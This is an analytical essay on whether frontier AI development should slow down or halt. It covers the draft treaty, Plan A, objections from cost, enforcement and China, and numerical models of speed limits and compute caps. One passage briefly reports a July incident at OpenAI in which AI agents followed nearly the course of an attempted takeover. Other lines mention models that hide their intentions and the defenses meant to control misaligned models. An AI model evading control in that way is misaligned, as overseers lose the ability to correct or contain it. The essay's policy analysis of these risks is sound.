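In the scenario, training stops after the two governments have agreed. By December 2026, the AI Futures Project wanted the pause to come first. Lifland argues that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Governments should then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S, which is an international halt; the group uses the 2025 draft treaty as its example of Plan S. Under Lifland's proposal, American development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race. It would then go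 as slowly as it could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

The last option is a slowdown, so the group does not think a halt is the only measure worth taking. Lifland also supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would like longer waiting periods. They disagree mainly about time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI helps with the safety research. The American lead over China is far shorter, so a domestic slowdown cannot provide enough time without an agreement.

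Whoever pauses first risks letting a rival catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would draw level after only about six months of an American pause. Kokotajlo has argued that much of China's progress depends on American progress. If so, an American pause would slow both countries.

### At which level to stop

The draft treaty and Plan A would both allow superintelligence only with evidence of safety. Until that evidence exists, the treaty would halt AI development close to the present level, while Plan A would let it continue to expert level and halt it there.

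Scher and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on more capable models to solve alignment. The first models able to do alignment research may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and better ones would be more dangerous to create. The models may also be misaligned, and people would then need a reliable way to get honest work out of them. The defenses in Plan A are meant to provide this, but it is unknown whether they would hold against expert-level models, and dozens of companies would have to apply them correctly for years.

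*Plan A* is more concerned about how long an agreement can last. A passage quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* warns that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another race. *Plan A* favors Plan S if the agreement is stable and more capable models would either add little to safety research or add more danger than help. It prefers its own approach if the agreement is fragile and the models are useful and safe. It also says the best version of Plan S would stop first, give the world several years to plan, and then resume, and would therefore differ less from Plan A than a permanent ban would.

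### What the argument depends on

The argument for a halt is strong when the dangerous level is close and the safety work would take much longer than the time left. Suppose the dangerous level is *D* years away at the default pace, and researchers need *S* years to learn how to make a model at that level safe. Slowing development to 1/*k* of the default pace gives them *kD* years, which is enough if *kD* is at least *S*. If the safety work takes ten years and the dangerous level is two years away, developers would have to slow to a fifth of the default pace. If the dangerous level is six months away, they would have to slow to a twentieth.

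Nobody knows *D* or, therefore, how much of a slowdown is enough. A halt of *S* years is long enough whatever *D* is, provided that the world has not already crossed the dangerous level. This is an advantage over any fixed speed limit, but a smaller one over Amodei's capability thresholds, which would also stop progress for as long as safety lagged behind. If the tests were as unreliable as those of Astra, though, a regulator might accept evidence that meant very little.

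The calculation treats *S* as fixed, but it may not be. If more capable models make safety research much faster, a controlled climb could reach a solution sooner than a halt. Kokotajlo estimates that finding a solution would probably take people alone more than a decade, and perhaps a few years with expert-level AI. However, existing models would remain available during a halt, and Anthropic's have already outperformed human researchers on one safety project. The relevant comparison is therefore between today's models and better ones. If today's models can do most of the useful work, a halt would delay a solution only slightly; otherwise, it may last for decades without producing the evidence needed to end it.

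A halt also has to last for those *S* years, and the evidence from arms control is mixed. As Astral Codex Ten notes, the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine led to the last one's suspension in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Hunt points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which dates from the 1990s and has been ratified by 98% of countries. But some expect superintelligence to make one country permanently dominant, which governments did not expect of chemical weapons, so the temptation to cheat on an AI treaty could be much stronger.

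The paper that proposes the draft treaty acknowledges that the treaty might fail before the safety work is finished. Leaders might then have to choose between the risk that a secret project would build superintelligence first and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build it themselves.

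## The case against both

People who want no restraint on frontier AI say that delay is certain to do harm, while the disaster it is meant to prevent is speculative. Daniel Castro makes this argument in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), which appeared four days after Amodei called for pacing. Castro sees no empirical basis for claims such as a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, because there is no historical record to calculate from and no model for deriving a probability from today's capabilities. For the disaster to happen, he argues, an AI would have to become vastly more capable, acquire aims that conflict with human interests, and gain the freedom and resources to pursue them. People would also have to fail to detect or contain it, and it would still have to overcome every remaining obstacle. Castro adds that progress could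 make AI safer, since more capable models would be better at finding software flaws and testing safeguards.

The missing record is a reason to distrust low estimates as well as high ones. Parts of Castro's chain have also happened outside a controlled setting, in the July incident at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, discussed the incident in lectures in November. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, on his account, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Those differences are large, but the chain has fewer untested links than Castro's essay implies.

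If Castro is right about the risk, neither a slowdown nor a halt is worth its downsides. Other objections apply even if the risk is serious, and some of them are much stronger against a halt than against a slowdown.

### What waiting would cost

If advanced AI could cure diseases and make people far richer, delaying it would cause some people to die or stay poor. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate on pausing AI, noted that many economic models imply enormous gains once AI can substitute for human labor, perhaps making the average person several orders of magnitude richer. A common reply comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued two decades earlier that a delay of more than ten million years might be justified if it lowered the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point. Barnett objected that this reasoning treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes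 that settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one.

Someone can reject both assumptions and still favor some delay. Even if AI could prevent every other cause of death, a person with a 1% chance of dying in the coming year would gain from a one-year delay if it lowered the chance of a fatal AI disaster by more than one percentage point. This threshold rises with age, so a purely selfish 85-year-old would accept much more risk from AI than a 20-year-old.

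Economic damage could come sooner. The investor Steve Eisman left a question on a podcast for Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a moratorium on AI data centers, asking whether he knew that stopping them would cause an immediate recession. Sanders replied that the companies should perhaps have thought about that before investing so much in a technology their own leaders call potentially very dangerous. Townhall's *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (2026) treats the answer as an admission. Sanders conceded only that AI significantly affects the economy, though he did not dispute the forecast.

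Eisman's forecast is plausible given the scale of AI investment, but it concerns a ban on data centers. If governments stopped only the training of more capable models, companies would still need data centers to serve their customers. They would probably build fewer, because part of today's investment is a bet on future models.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in September 2026 that a well-designed pause would sacrifice much less than people assume, and might even speed up other technologies for a while. Millidge considers only a narrow slice of AI work deeply dangerous, mainly using AI for AI research, chip design and AI-related coding, and training models in the strategic skills they would need to take over. Using AI to prove theorems or predict the shapes of proteins is safe by comparison. AI models' abilities are uneven because they depend on the data and training tasks that developers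 supply. Companies now put enormous resources into automating AI research. If a pause forbade only that, they could move those resources to biology or materials science. Millidge guesses that a model trained only for biology, with as much compute and data as a current frontier model, could be 10 to 100 times as capable in that field.

Companies seem to have room to shift their efforts. In *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said that the leading companies other than Google have few people working on healthcare, in some cases one or none, because their revenue comes from coding. Existing models would also remain available, and 80,000 Hours argues that they could transform science, medicine and the economy without further gains in capability.

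Millidge accepts that other fields would eventually progress more slowly than they would have with steadily improving general models. The narrow pause would also be harder to enforce than a ban on large training runs, because inspectors would have to check which data and tasks went into each run. Companies might train the dangerous skills anyway by insisting that practice at AI research also helps a model do biology. But they would have less reason to cheat if they could keep making money from everything else. The weakest part of the argument is the factor of 10 to 100, which is a guess. If specialized models turn out to be much worse at science than general ones, a pause would delay scientific progress nearly as much as its critics fear.

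Both a slowdown and a halt do harm by delaying AI's benefits, but a slowdown does less harm for the same total delay. Suppose again that developers either stretch twelve months of progress over thirty-six or pause for two years and then continue at full speed. The last model arrives two years late either way. A model halfway there, which would have taken six months at the default pace, arrives after eighteen months under the slowdown and after thirty under the pause. Patients who could benefit from that model would wait one extra year under the slowdown and two under the pause.

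### Whether a pause would end

Barnett's main worry in 2023 was an indefinite pause, by which he meant legal restrictions that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end. Such a pause need not last forever. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose one. He was unsure about the merits of a brief pause but thought an indefinite one would be substantially worse and would probably do more harm than good.

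A lasting halt could come about in several ways. Governments could legislate one from the start, out of the kind of fear that led them to ban human cloning. They could also extend a pause meant to be temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany suspended part of its nuclear program for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that they amounted to a ban. Building a nuclear plant in the United States is legal, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990.

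Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default. Ordinary tests cannot prove a new model safe to people who fear that it might hide its intentions, and he doubted that anyone could supply such proof within decades. Leaders might also hesitate to end a long pause because of the overhang it had created. People with other motives, such as protecting jobs, could also campaign to keep the restrictions. That last point has become more credible since 2023. Townhall reports that roughly 70% of Americans now oppose AI data centers in their communities, often because of the centers' appearance or their effects on utility bills and property values. Progress in alignment would not address those objections.

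Past moratoriums have had mixed outcomes. In 1974, scientists adopted a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, but they soon lifted it. A moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests that began in 1958 was followed by a treaty five years later, and the bans on human cloning are still in force.

A newer version of the objection holds that even a pause that ended on schedule might do lasting damage. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that rapid AI progress depends on investment, which in turn depends on momentum and market mood. A pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a period in which money and interest drain away, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to advance AI. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But an AI winter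 need not be permanent. The field recovered from funding collapses in the 1970s and the late 1980s.

Katja Grace, who argued in 2022 that slowing AI development deserved a proper hearing, sees little risk that a pause would last an extremely long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, future people are unlikely to forget about it, and that refusing to stop for fear of what they might decide treats the present generation as much wiser than the next. She also considers the stakes of regulating too much tiny compared with those of regulating too little. She says she wrote these points very quickly, and the disagreement puzzles her enough that she wonders whether she is missing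 something.

Barnett's own reasoning partly supports Grace. He expects a country that broke a global ban to become extremely rich, possibly richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. That reward would also give governments a powerful reason to lift the ban. Nuclear power and cloning never offered anything comparable, so they are weak precedents. However, Grace's reply does not solve the problem of proof. If nobody can show that a more capable model is safe, governments considering a restart will still have the fear that led them to stop.

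Some advocates of a halt intend an indefinite pause. The 2025 draft treaty has no end date, so it fits Barnett's definition of one. Its supporters can answer only that ending the halt without evidence of safety would be worse.

This objection is strongest against a halt, but it also applies to some slowdowns. American nuclear power resembles a slowdown in which regulators kept tightening the rules. Amodei's capability thresholds could have the same result if companies could never produce evidence that satisfied the regulator. A fixed waiting period carries much less of this risk, because the wait ends on a known date unless an agency extends it.

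### Policing a halt

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, argued on November 18 that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", Constantin reports. He was responding to Hendrycks, who had called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs during their panel at the DealBook Summit in New York. Hendrycks said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years, so something blunter was now necessary. His pause would exempt narrow models such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and companies could keep selling access to existing models. They would use the time to make those models more reliable and secure, and to help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

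Barnett explained the reasoning behind this fear in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, the price would return to its old level after about three and a half halvings, or roughly seven to ten years. Better methods reduce the cost further, and they often come from small experiments and published ideas. Inspectors would at first have to watch only a few large data centers, but eventually they would have to watch ordinary computers and scientific discussion. Barnett tentatively concluded that keeping AI paused for more than a few decades might require a global police state.

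Barnett also feared that such a state would do damage that outlasted the pause. East Germans' political attitudes still differ from those of West Germans, decades after reunification. He accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he did not think the arguments had shown that one was clearly imminent.

Hodak's description does not fit the first years of a halt. Frontier training needs very large, conspicuous facilities, which governments can inspect without monitoring the general public. Hendrycks's version would require little more than these inspections, although better training methods would gradually make it less effective. The draft treaty's limits on research are meant to address this. They would intrude seriously on thousands of people, but would still be far from exhaustive surveillance. The objection grows stronger over time, as more people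 become able to build what the law forbids.

The difficulty of enforcement is mainly an objection to a long halt. Under a halt, the limit on capability stays fixed while cheaper chips and better methods enable more people to exceed it. A slowdown needs inspectors too, and a worldwide one would need them in every country with enough chips to break the limit. But the limit rises during a slowdown, so people with cheaper chips and better methods are less likely to exceed it.

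### Is it too early?

Another group of critics accepts that a pause may become necessary but thinks this is the wrong time. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took this view in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in late November. The reason, in a line from the conversation that is also its subtitle, is that people "still won't understand what's at stake" if a pause begins now. They might then use the time badly or soon stop supporting the pause. If nothing dramatic happened, they might decide the pause had been pointless and refuse a later one that mattered more.

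In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will lead AI to surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The gap comes mostly from their different views of a software-only singularity, in which recursive self-improvement continues without any extra chips until perhaps ten years of progress have taken place in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin to assign it a high probability, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He also thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless governments or companies slow down substantially.

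They also disagree about how future AIs would treat humans they far outnumber and outthink, and about whether the mostly pleasant behavior of current models is good evidence of that.

The two agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both said that the difference between 20% and 50% is not huge, and that either figure is high enough for society to need a sensible plan, which it does not have. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty may be necessary.

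That agreement weakens the case for waiting. Erdil himself estimates about a one in five chance that experts will lose their lead over AI before 2029, and a pause postponed until everyone understands the danger may come too late to help. As a middle course, Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, rules and risk management to slow sharply later.

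Polls suggest that public support for restraining AI is broad but shallow. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, from October 2026, cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development. In another survey, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI ranked only 22nd among 39 issues in importance to voters, and support for restraint might not survive a recession. This is a problem for an immediate halt, because its drawbacks would be obvious at once. A mild slowdown would require much less of the public, and the objection hardly applies to preparations for a later pause.

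### China and the US government

The US government has given several reasons for rejecting a slowdown, most of them about China. In May 2026, Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). A month later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website.

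When the heads of the AI companies asked for a slowdown in September, Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and said that whoever wins with AI wins. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that rushed regulation would lose the race to China and that industries could regulate themselves. Vice President JD Vance's advice to anyone building Frankenstein, quoted in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, was to "stop." He put the responsibility on the companies, which he thought already had the power to prevent a disaster.

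A company can stop its own project, as Vance says, but if it stops alone, it loses customers, investors and researchers to its competitors, and most of the danger remains. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The journalist Shakeel Hashim called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would benefit from slowing down but each participant has a strong reason to keep going. Hashim argued that governments exist to solve such problems by setting a minimum standard for all companies. That is a good answer to Vance within one country, but it does not answer Trump or Johnson, because no government has authority over both the United States and China.

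Advocates of a pause answer critics by proposing an agreement that would bind both the United States and China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, Scott Alexander complains that the public debate has mostly failed to get past critics who falsely claim that a pause has to be unilateral. His complaint is fair for the best-known proposals, since the draft treaty and Plan A both depend on Chinese participation. Critics can still doubt that China would join or keep its word. The US administration does not regard cooperation as impossible. In October, Bessent said that the United States would propose to China a warning system for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. Such a system would be far easier to agree on than a limit on development.

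The government's tone had softened by then, too, and the administration had accepted some safety measures, though no limit on speed. Mowshowitz's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* describes an October agreement in which the leading companies voluntarily committed to internal controls and to internal and external review. Johnson now thought "a little oversight" would be appropriate. Trump still intended to answer requests for a slowdown with "let's go" and "let's win".

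National Review also questioned motives, pointing out that Amodei and Altman already lead the industry and would benefit if regulation entrenched their companies as something like public utilities. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation because the companies discourage employees from talking about extinction risk, and some of the most worried have resigned in order to speak. Neither point settles the matter, because an executive can be sincere about a danger and still prefer rules that suit the company. The suspicion applies more to a slowdown than to a halt. A rich company can afford licensing and testing more easily than a newcomer can, whereas a halt would also stop the leaders' next models.

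The objection about China, by contrast, applies to any restraint that only the United States adopts. Suppose the American lead is six months and Chinese developers continue at the default pace. An American halt would use up the lead in six months, slowing to a third of the default pace would use it up in nine, and slowing to half would use it up in twelve. A slowdown strong enough to give safety researchers much extra time would therefore lose the lead almost as quickly as a halt.

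## When a slowdown delays AI as much as a halt

A slowdown to a third of the default pace delays AI two-thirds as much as a halt of the same length. With enough investment in AI, slowing it could cause nearly as much delay as stopping it. But heavy investment is also a reason to think the opposite, that AI would keep advancing quickly on a small fraction of its present funding. Both can be right because a slowdown can mean a fixed speed limit, a proportional cut or a spending limit, and higher investment affects each differently.

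The formulas and round numbers below are a simplified illustration, not findings from the literature. They count progress in equal units and assume that once a restraint ends, development continues at the default pace from the level it has reached. If development went faster than that to catch up, the delays would be shorter.

### A fixed speed limit

Suppose capabilities would grow by *g* units a year at the default pace, and governments limit growth to *v* units a year for *T* years. Capabilities then grow by *vT* units over the period, which would have taken *vT*/*g* years without the limit. The delay is therefore *T* − *vT*/*g*, or *T*(1 − *v*/*g*). A halt of the same length causes a delay of *T*, so the slowdown delays AI by 1 − *v*/*g* times as much as the halt would.

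For example, suppose a law limits AI progress to 1 unit a year for two years, so developers gain 2 units. At a default pace of 3 units a year, they would have made those gains in 0.67 years, so the delay is 1.33 years. If heavier investment has raised the default pace to 10 units a year, they would have needed only 0.2 years, so the delay is 1.8 years. A two-year halt would cause a delay of 2 years in either case. The slowdown comes closer to the halt as investment rises because the law allows the same amount of progress but prevents more of what would otherwise have happened.

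Under the strictest speed limit mentioned so far, AI would take five to ten years to repeat the progress of 2025. Two years under that limit would bring 20 to 40% of 2025's progress. This would delay AI by 1.6 to 1.8 years at the 2025 pace, or by 1.8 to 1.9 years if the default pace has since doubled, as METR found for easily measured tasks at Anthropic. A milder limit would delay AI much less than a halt. If governments returned AI to its earlier trend, METR's time horizon would double every seven months instead of every 3.6. It would double 3.4 times in two years, which would take about a year at the present rate, so the delay would be just under a year, about half that of a two-year halt.

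A fixed speed limit delays AI more if progress would otherwise accelerate. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, with the first half of the capability gains taking about 15 months and the second half only 3. A speed limit equal to the average pace of the first half would stretch the second half to 15 months. The second AI would then arrive 12 months late, which is 80% of the delay from a 15-month halt. These figures come from a scenario based partly on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements.

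Rising investment also makes the limit harder to enforce. To hold AI to 1 unit a year, governments must cut the pace to a third if the default is 3 units and to a tenth if it is 10. If they do this by restricting compute, they might have to cut compute much more deeply than the pace. In the model, quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. Cutting the pace to a third would then leave researchers with a ninth of their compute, and cutting it to a tenth would leave them with a hundredth. Gan assumes this relationship rather than measuring it. If it is roughly right, a slowdown that delays AI almost as much as a halt must also take almost as much from the companies as a halt would.

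### A proportional cut

A rule could instead divide the default pace *g* by a fixed factor *k*. The permitted pace is then *g*/*k*, and the slowdown achieves a share 1 − 1/*k* of a halt's delay. This share doesn't depend on the default pace, so extra investment doesn't bring the slowdown any closer to a halt. Halving the pace achieves half of a halt's delay, and cutting it to a tenth achieves 90%. The table compares a cut to a tenth with the fixed limit of 1 unit a year, each lasting two years.

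| Default pace (units a year) | Delay from a halt | Delay from a limit of 1 unit a year | Delay from a tenfold cut | Progress during the tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 years | 1.33 years | 1.8 years | 0.6 units |
| 10 | 2 years | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 2 units |
| 100 | 2 years | 1.98 years | 1.8 years | 20 units |

The tenfold cut is stricter than the fixed limit if the default pace is 3 units a year, but much looser if the pace is 100 units a year. At the faster pace, developers would gain 20 units under the cut and 2 under the fixed limit, although the two delays differ by only about two months. When AI is advancing very fast, policies that cause similar delays can therefore allow very different gains in capability.

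Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed something like a proportional cut. Windows Central describes it as a "global soft pause button" that could cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time, so that humanity could prepare. If the pace of AI fell in proportion to compute, this would achieve 90% to 99% of the delay from a halt. If research speed instead followed the square-root relationship in Gan's model, a 90% cut would achieve only 68% of that delay, and a 99% cut would achieve 90%.

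Rules that limit research to a share of a company's compute are weaker still when that compute is growing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model to examine a rule that reserves most compute for customers and safety research. The rule cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7%, which initially slows it by a factor of about 2.5. If every step took 2.5 times as long, the 18-month period would last about 46 months. It lasts only 30 because compute doubles every six months, so the company reaches each level of capability with more compute than it would have had there at full speed. The resulting 12-month delay is 40% of what a 30-month halt would cause, compared with the 61% that the simple formula gives. To keep the rule from weakening, regulators would have to tighten the limit as compute grew.

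### A limit on spending

Steady improvements in AI models have required exponential increases in computing power. If each improvement costs many times as much as the last, a limit on spending can stop progress altogether.

Suppose one generation of models costs $1 billion to develop, the next $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion. A legal limit of $20 billion per generation would allow the second but not the third, and so would a limit of $90 billion. The more companies invest, the sooner they reach the limit and have to stop. Development can also stop without any law if the next generation costs more than any company or government is willing to pay.

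A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has built a strategy on that possibility. The writer wants people to give up the word "pause" because it confuses a global moratorium with slowing. The great powers would have to agree on a moratorium and enforce it, perhaps with the threat of violence, whereas slowing can work through ordinary safety rules, legal liability or one country's own limits on compute. If the cost of better models is already slowing AI, keeping it slow may only require that nobody considers advanced AI important enough to raise such enormous sums. Several measures together might even stop development. The writer thinks slowing could plausibly gain years or decades, but doubts that it could last indefinitely without a more stable arrangement.

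By late 2026, companies considered advanced AI important enough to spend heavily on it. Anthropic alone plans to spend $518 billion on cloud, computing and infrastructure commitments in the coming years, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). A government that wanted costs to slow AI development would now have to limit spending by law or make investors far less enthusiastic.

Money may still become a constraint within a few years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew threefold, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the supply of chips. Continued fourfold growth would require investment in AI chips and data centers to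 more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

Even then, Epoch AI expects progress to slow, possibly for a long time, but not to stop, since chips would keep improving and companies could train new models with the compute they had. In an illustrative forecast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that if compute grew more slowly, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast does not account for a possible software-only singularity.

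### Falling costs turn the stop into a slowdown

A spending limit stops progress only until the next step becomes cheap enough to fit within it. If the step costs *B* times the limit, and costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, the delay lasts ln *B* / ln *r* years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If costs fall threefold a year, a step that costs ten times the limit is delayed by about 2.1 years, and a step that costs a hundred times the limit is delayed by about 4.2 years. Making the limit ten times as strict therefore adds only about 2.1 years.

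Better chips alone would lower the barrier much more slowly. Epoch AI says chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a tenfold barrier would last almost nine years. Most of the assumed threefold fall must therefore come from better methods, so a government that wanted the barrier to last would have to restrict research as well as spending.

Under a permanent spending limit, developers have to wait for costs to fall before they can afford each new step. If each step costs ten times as much as the last and costs fall to a third each year, they take a step every 2.1 years. Now suppose there is no limit and budgets triple each year, as OpenAI's compute spending was due to do between 2025 and 2026. What a company can afford then grows ninefold a year, and it takes a step about every 1.05 years. Freezing the budget therefore looks like a halt for the first two years,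 but over many steps it halves the pace of AI and so causes only half the delay that a halt would.

The effect also depends on which spending the law counts. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. A limit on the cost of a final run would not restrict the other 90%, which includes the experiments that find cheaper methods. A competitor that learns from the leader what works can also skip much of this exploration and repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost.

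### What a tenth of the money still buys

AI budgets have grown so quickly that a tenth of today's would have been large a few years ago. In May 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court that the company expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power that year, according to News' *OpenAI to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. A tenfold cut in 2026 would therefore have left the company about $5 billion, nearly three-quarters of what it spent on compute in 2024, when it released GPT-4o and previewed the reasoning model o3.

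Two years of improvement in chips would also let $5 billion buy as much computing as about $8.5 billion did in 2024, although a shortage in early 2026 raised chip rental prices by roughly 30%, which would cancel most of that gain. OpenAI would also have the methods and coding agents it had developed since 2024.

Anthropic's figures give almost the same result. Reuters puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 amount, which implies about $2.4 billion in 2024. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A tenth of that is nearly three-quarters of its average half-year spending in 2024. Research spending grew faster than the rest. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion in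 the first half of 2026, compared with at least $1.20 billion a year earlier. A tenfold cut would have reduced that part of the budget to about half its level in early 2025.

A company can also work with the chips it already has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A tenth of the later figure is 170,000, well above what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4.

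For the companies that build data centers, the same cut would be far more severe. According to S&P Global (2026), Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft planned to invest $495 billion in 2026, six times as much as in 2020. A tenfold cut would therefore take them below their 2020 level. Fitzgerald calculates that these three companies and Meta together invested 84% as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024. But a cut in investment reduces the number of new chips and leaves the existing ones running, so the world's compute would take years to fall by anything like 90%.

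Even Buterin's more drastic proposal, which would take existing compute out of use, might not slow every developer. In Epoch AI's main scenario, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. A 90% cut would have left 1.6 million, nearly as many as OpenAI alone was using. If one company had secured all the remaining chips, it could have continued almost as before while everyone else stopped. A worldwide cut therefore also needs rules about who gets the remaining compute.

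So development would very probably continue after a tenfold cut in funding. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also supports this, concluding that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow the search for better methods dramatically. This is consistent with the formula for a proportional cut. A tenfold cut in the pace delays AI by 90% as much as a halt but still allows a tenth of the default progress, which is a lot when the default is very fast. A tenfold cut in the budget would probably slow AI by less than tenfold.

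### The same delay with a different outcome

Measuring a slowdown by the delay it causes can make it look more like a halt than it is. Suppose AI becomes dangerous 10 units above today's level, and governments slow progress to 1 unit a year with no end date. AI then crosses the threshold in year 10. At a default pace of 10 units a year, it would have crossed in year 1, so the slowdown delays it by nine years. At a default pace of 100 units a year, the delay is 9.9 years, or 99% of what a ten-year halt would achieve. But AI still crosses the threshold in year 10, whereas under a lasting halt it would never cross it.

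A halt that ends after ten years would do little better than this slowdown. Once development resumed at the default pace of 10 units a year, AI would cross the threshold in year 11, which is still too early if safety research needs fifteen years.

The ten-year halt and the slowdown still differ in which models people have before the danger and how quickly they reach it. In year 9 of the slowdown, people have models 9 units more capable than today's and 1 unit below the danger. Under the halt, they still have today's models in year 9, and developers cover all 10 units in a single year once it ends. Amodei and others who want to study more capable models would prefer the slowdown. Someone who thinks the danger might begin at 5 units instead of 10 would prefer the halt, since the slowdown would reach 5 units in year 5.

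The share 1 − *v*/*g* holds only for capability levels that developers have not reached when the restraint ends, so it does not apply to dangers this close. The earlier example had a two-year limit of 1 unit a year and a default pace of 10. If the danger begins 1.5 units away, AI reaches it after eighteen months, while the law is still in force. Without the law, AI would have reached it in about two months, so the delay is 1.35 years. A two-year halt would have delayed it by 2 years. The slowdown achieves about two-thirds of the halt's delay, although the formula gives 90%.

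Two measures can delay the final milestone by the same amount, or use up the same part of a lead, and still differ in risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of training a more capable one, which depends on how far capabilities advance. Slowing down spreads the same advance over more months. This adds to the time spent at each capability level but doesn't change the danger of the advance, unless researchers learn enough in the extra time to make the models safer. A pause removes the danger from new training while it lasts, but existing models remain in use.

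The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule that reserves compute for customers and safety would raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points, because AI would spend more time at every level. A 12-month pause at the start, which uses up the same one-year lead, would lower it by 4.7 points. The pause holds AI at a level where little can go wrong, and the compute that accumulates during it lets the company move through the more dangerous levels faster. The benefit depends on this catch-up and could become a loss if very fast progress were itself more dangerous.

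When safety research works, the two measures reduce risk by nearly the same amount. Across ten versions of the model, the rule on compute lowers the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause that moves the freed compute into safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. In this model, the amount of protection matters far more than whether companies spend the extra year developing AI slowly or not at all.

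## How much AI progress depends on money and computing power

AI models improve when developers multiply the compute used to train them, so each further step costs more than the last. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks in one score. Estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) imply that a tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's ECI score by about 15 points. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP therefore adds about as many points as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step takes ten times as much compute.

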